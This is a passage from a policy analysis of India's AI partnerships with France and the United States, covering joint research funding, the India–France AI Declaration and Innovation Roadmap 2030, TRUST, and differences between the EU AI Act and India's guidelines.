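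Applicants to the joint call also have to consider the social and economic effects of their project where relevant, and fairness is one of the call's topics. But the call treats fairness as a mathematical problem, such as how to design a system that is fair by construction. It would not fund a study of how AI affects French schools or jobs in Indian call centres. CEFIPRA already supports some social science and could run a programme for such studies.

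### Research with the United States

The United States has announced larger research commitments than France. The Global Challenges Institute planned under iCET would be roughly thirty times the size of the French–Indian AI call, though it might not cover AI. The $2 million programme of 2023 for AI and quantum technology aimed at commercial products as well as research.

Much of the routine joint research went through the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research. In their joint statement of June 2023, Biden and Modi welcomed 35 joint projects in emerging technologies that the NSF and India's Department of Science and Technology were funding. The NSF also worked with other Indian agencies on subjects including machine learning, semiconductors and connected vehicles.

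In February 2025, Trump and Modi announced a partnership between the NSF and India's Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a young agency that the Indian government created to centralize more of its research funding. According to the joint statement on narendramodi.in, they will research "critical and emerging technologies". The statement gives no budget, date for a first call for proposals or list of subjects. It is unclear what the two agencies have funded together since. Joint AI projects could continue under the NSF's older arrangements with other Indian agencies, which do not depend on the new partnership.

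INDUS Innovation, announced in the same statement, is meant to connect companies, universities and investors. Trump and Modi modelled it on INDUS-X, which links American and Indian defence start-ups, and wanted to do the same for space, energy and other emerging technologies. They did not mention AI or commit any money. INDUS Innovation is closer to the Station F exchange than to a research grant, but they did not specify how many companies would take part or who would host them.

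In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget for the following year by more than half. Congress later rejected most of the cut, but the prospect of losing so much money made it harder for the agency to start a new foreign programme. The proposal may have slowed the partnership, although this is only an inference from the timing.

In February 2025 Trump and Modi committed to "streamlining avenues for legal mobility of students and professionals", but that September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American universities and technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. The fee made it much more expensive for a university to recruit a researcher from India, but it did not prevent joint projects in which each team stays in its own country. The United States also started far ahead of France in attracting Indian students, with more than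 300,000 in early 2025, ten times as many as France hopes to have by 2030.

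## Governance: shared principles with France, protected technology with the United States

India and France have agreed mainly on principles for how people should design and use AI. India and the United States once discussed similar principles, but since February 2025 they have said more about protecting the technology itself. These promises matter only if they change what officials or companies do.

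### The clauses of the AI Declaration

The Lokmat Times carried the news agency ANI's detailed account of the India–France AI Declaration. The account is a close paraphrase, so some verbs may differ from those in the text that Modi and Macron signed.

India and France want norms and standards for AI to reflect democratic values. They could pursue this by coordinating their delegates at the International Organization for Standardization, where national experts negotiate technical standards that many companies follow. They also affirm that AI must respect human rights and international law, but this adds little because both countries already have those obligations under treaties.

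Modi and Macron also made a much more ambitious promise to ensure that AI does not cause discrimination or inequality, spread false information or worsen bias. Taken literally, this means a single biased recruitment tool would break the promise. To come close to keeping it, a government would have to make developers test their systems for bias and give a regulator the power to inspect the results. Modi and Macron did not commit to either step. The promise is so broad that both countries break it all the time, which makes it easy to ignore.

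The two governments also promise free and open resources for all countries, researchers and citizens, to keep control of AI from becoming too concentrated. They set no budget for the public datasets, software and computing time this would require. France supports Current AI, a €400 million international programme for AI in the public interest. *Towards a Franco-Indian alliance based on shared principles for artificial intelligence*, by the Paris technology lawyers Ancenys and Baladi, cites it as an example of French policy. But Current AI is separate from the Declaration and would exist without it.

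The Declaration's clauses on data allow India and France to have very different rules. Modi and Macron want AI to comply with "applicable legal frameworks" on intellectual property, privacy and personal data, and they want developers to have clear rules about training data. But the applicable laws are each country's own. Under EU law, copyright owners can generally refuse to let companies train commercial models on their work. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a system in which owners could not refuse but would receive royalties.

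France and India promise "concrete synergies" between their existing initiatives on child safety online. France makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, and India's data protection law requires a parent's consent before a company processes a child's data. Regulators could compare methods of checking ages without any change in the law, so this is one of the easier clauses to carry out.

The clause on digital public infrastructure covers the shared identity, payment and data systems on which India has built many public services. India and France want to develop common data resources, open-source tools and training so that AI can use such systems. The Embassy of India, Paris, lists joint workshops on the subject in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and yearly half-day sessions for 45 French civil servants. Much of this work began before the Declaration. The two countries have also chosen mobility, commerce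 and culture as the first areas for connecting their platforms, but the embassy does not mention any AI system resulting from the work.

These clauses carry no penalty for a government that ignores them. ANI's account includes no deadlines, progress reports or complaints procedure. In their February 2026 joint statement, published by PMIndia, Modi and Macron recalled the Declaration and restated its principles but did not review progress on them.

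### Roundtables and "trusted AI"

Officials and outside experts had started discussing these subjects shortly before the Declaration, at two India–France AI Policy Roundtables. The first was in Bengaluru on 25 January 2025 and the second was in Paris on 10 February, during the summit. Each was scheduled for 90 minutes, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. At these "Track 1.5" meetings, officials talk with academics and companies but do not negotiate. Abhishek Singh, the head of India's national AI programme, chaired the first with Marc Lamy, France's consul general in Bengaluru. Diplomats from the two foreign ministries chaired the second.

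The organisers' aims for the first meeting were in some ways more specific than the Declaration. They wanted common terminology, shared lists of risks and self-regulation that companies could demonstrate. They also wanted a database of AI incidents, meaning cases where AI had caused harm or nearly done so. The database does not appear in the office's summary of the discussion or in the two governments' Innovation Roadmap 2030.

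The third roundtable, in Bengaluru in November 2025, had a more senior French chair in Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI. IndBiz's *India-France hold third AI policy roundtable ahead of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025) reported that the French delegation advocated responsible AI and industrial cooperation on computing power. Participants included executives from the French companies Atos and Sopra Steria and the Indian company Infosys. The roundtables let officials and companies exchange views, but they could not commit either government to anything.

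In June 2026, Modi and Macron addressed some of the same subjects in the Innovation Roadmap 2030, which PMIndia published. The first of its four parts, "trusted AI", has sections on general safety, child safety and data sharing.

On general safety, the two governments repeat much of the Declaration, saying they will promote AI that respects democratic values and human rights, prevents discrimination and misinformation, and supports the UN's development goals. They add that their regulators and standards bodies should work towards "interoperable, risk-based approaches". Under a risk-based approach, a system that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than a spam filter. Interoperable rules can differ between countries but let a company reuse much of its testing and paperwork. The clause covers "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which the Declaration did not single out. It also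 includes a condition that cooperation must not stifle innovation or national development, which either government could cite to reject a rule it disliked.

The two governments now call child safety "a priority" and name three subjects for joint work: age checks that protect privacy, products with safety features built in from the start, and safety standards for AI systems that interact with children. The standards should be "outcome-based", so a regulator would look at what happens to children who use a chatbot as well as whether the company followed a procedure. This is the clearest advance on the Declaration because it gives officials definite topics to work on, though there is still no deadline.

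Data sharing is the only part of the pillar that already has a project, the joint pilot study on heart attacks. India offers its consent system, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which researchers plan to use in the study. France offers its health data platforms and its work on "trusted data spaces", in which organisations share data under common rules. The governments will also encourage their regulators, standards bodies and data intermediaries to work together.

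### The Joint AI Working Group

Modi and Macron agreed on the Joint AI Working Group the same day. Misri, the Indian foreign secretary, said it would focus on AI "and its global governance", according to ANI's *India-France Unveil Innovation Roadmap 2030 with 13 Key Outcomes During Modi’s Visit* (2026). PMIndia's list of outcomes leaves out the word "global". This could matter because a group on global governance might mostly prepare joint positions for summits and the United Nations, while a group on AI governance in general could also compare French and Indian regulation.

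Neither government seems to have published the group's members, terms of reference or timetable, and there is no public sign that it had met by early December 2026. Other Indo-French bodies have started faster. The Tribune's *India, France hold first joint working group meeting on critical minerals cooperation* reported that the working group on critical minerals first met in July 2026. That was less than five months after Modi and Macron welcomed a declaration of intent on the subject.

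The Economic Security Dialogue is an even closer comparison, because the leaders announced it alongside the AI group. Misri and Martin Briens, the top official at the French foreign ministry, held its first meeting in Paris on 10 November, according to IANS's *India and France deepen cooperation in space, critical technologies and economic security* (2026). By then its name included "Critical Technologies", so officials may have discussed AI, although the Indian embassy emphasised supply chains. The AI group is only six months old and could still meet soon.

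### From trustworthy AI to protected technology

The White House fact sheet on the January 2023 launch of iCET called for common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, in line with democratic values. France could easily have accepted these terms. That June, Biden and Modi promised to work together on "trustworthy and responsible AI", including generative AI, and to reduce discrimination and bias. They did not name a body to write the standards or set a date for them.

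Some of the wording that India and France used in 2025 was originally American. In the Declaration, quoted in Rediff's *India & France*, they recall their commitment to "promote safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The phrase closely follows a resolution led by Biden's government, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024.

In writing about TRUST, by contrast, Trump and Modi encouraged the use of "verified technology vendors" and promised to protect sensitive technologies. A verified vendor is a supplier that a government has checked for security risks, and in practice such checks mostly keep out Chinese equipment. India already had a similar policy for its telecoms companies, which have had to buy new equipment from government-approved sources since 2021. In the passage on AI, the two leaders also promised to "reduce regulatory barriers",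 but they did not specify which ones. The promise could cover American export licences, Indian permits for data centres or laws on AI itself.

"Trust" in the partnership with France is therefore mostly about whether an AI system treats its users fairly and safely, while in the partnership with the United States it is mostly about whether a supplier or customer is a security risk. A system from a verified American vendor could still discriminate against job applicants.

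The change of president explains much of the shift. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. On 11 February 2025, his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Trump and Modi launched TRUST two days later.

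It was not the only cause. Biden had also tried to protect American technology, most obviously with the chip rule of January 2025. Modi had been asking for easier access to that technology since at least 2023, so he had little reason to delay TRUST over its lack of language on bias.

### The Paris summit statement

India and France signed the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States did not. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries also signed, but Britain did not. The statement's priorities, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, include wider access to AI, openness, safety and avoiding market concentration.

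The list of countries that signed the Paris statement is limited evidence of a split between France and the United States. China signed without sharing French or Indian views on democracy. Britain declined partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security and global governance, which was nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. A year later, the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration from India's AI Impact Summit.

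### Testing, incidents and severe risks

None of these texts commits anyone to test an advanced model, share reports of serious incidents or act if a model poses a severe risk, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The benchmarks in the iCET fact sheet came fairly close, but officials did not say who should run these standard tests or what should happen to a model that failed. The clause on frontier models in the Innovation Roadmap 2030 only encourages officials to cooperate. The "controls" in TRUST are meant to keep the technology from the wrong buyers and would do little about a dangerous model that an approved company released. According to Krishnamurthy, discussion of AI's risks was on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

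India and France could have gone further without a treaty by asking their national AI safety institutes, both announced in early 2025, to run joint tests or exchange incident reports. The roadmap does not mention either institute.

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, Modi called for common standards and testing frameworks for AI, and cited civil aviation and shipping as models (Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026)). Aviation is a demanding model because governments certify airliners before they carry passengers and investigate crashes. The roadmap Modi had adopted with Macron three days earlier contained no such measures.

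### How close India's rules are to France's

In their February 2025 joint statement, Modi and Macron described a "philosophical convergence" in their approaches to AI. The two countries share many principles, but their rules for developers differ widely. France applies the EU AI Act, while India relies mostly on voluntary guidelines and older laws.

| | EU AI Act, which applies in France | India |
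|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding law since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Guidelines of November 2025, alongside laws on data and online content |
| Most capable general-purpose models | Developers must test them and reduce severe risks | No specific legal duty to test them |
| Serious incidents | Developers of those models must report them to the EU's AI Office | The guidelines propose a national database and encourage reporting |
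| Maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the guidelines |

A developer with worldwide sales of €10 billion could face a European fine of up to €300 million. In India, it could skip the tests without breaking any rule specific to AI.

The French and Indian governments' views on AI regulation differ less than their laws do. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the EU should let developers of general-purpose models largely regulate themselves, which is close to India's current position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. India regulates content more strictly than models. Since February 2026 it has required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to act on some takedown orders within three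 hours.

France cannot change the AI Act in a working group with India, so any convergence will probably have to be voluntary. Ancenys and Baladi say the two countries do not need uniform rules. They propose a non-binding "common grammar" of principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. These principles are so close to the Declaration's that companies would probably gain little from another list.

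Their proposal for a joint regulatory sandbox is more useful. In a sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. The lawyers' example, Setu-Pont, comes from the France India AI Initiative's *Indo-French Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a white paper that Bouverot endorsed. The lawyers worked on its regulation chapter. Under Setu-Pont, French carmakers would train driving software on Indian road data, and Indian start-ups would get access to artificial data from France. The project would use federated learning, in which a model trains where the data is stored and only the model updates are shared. Regulators would learn where French and Indian rules conflict, but the governments have not adopted the idea so far.

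### Strategic autonomy or conflicting commitments

India has good reasons to work with both partners. The United States has the chips and the strongest models, while France shares India's interest in open models and has a vote on EU rules. The texts of the agreements hardly clash, because they contain so few specific duties. The Innovation Roadmap 2030 includes a proviso about not stifling innovation that would fit easily into an American text.

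Events in June 2026 gave India a reason to have more than one partner. The US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using newly released software, according to *'Cooperative AI' on the table as Modi, Macron aim to deepen ties* (Mohan, 2026). In Nice, Macron criticised the "temptation to close up the AI models" and said that India and France believed in open ones (*Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI*, Paris Guardian, 2026). At the G7 three days later, Modi said that democracies should have access to frontier models to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

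TRUST did not guarantee India that access, and an American official could cite its language on sensitive technology to defend such an order. Macron gave Modi political support and, as host of the G7, a place to make his argument, but he could not give him an equivalent French model.

The two partnerships could still conflict once India writes more detailed rules. India has promised France that it will help prevent concentration in AI, while some of the largest American cloud companies are building its data centres. In their trade statement of February 2026, India and the United States also agreed to address "burdensome practices" that affect digital trade. If India makes developers pay royalties for training data, American companies will probably pay the most, and the US government could call the royalties a trade barrier.

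There is little evidence so far that American pressure has changed India's AI rules. An Indian government subcommittee published its proposals on AI governance before TRUST existed, and participants in the first two roundtables with France welcomed them. India tightened its rules on AI-generated content a year into TRUST, although many of the platforms that must comply are American. This record fits strategic autonomy better than deference to Washington. But India does not yet seem to have adopted a rule that would cost American model developers much money, so nobody knows how Washington would respond to one.
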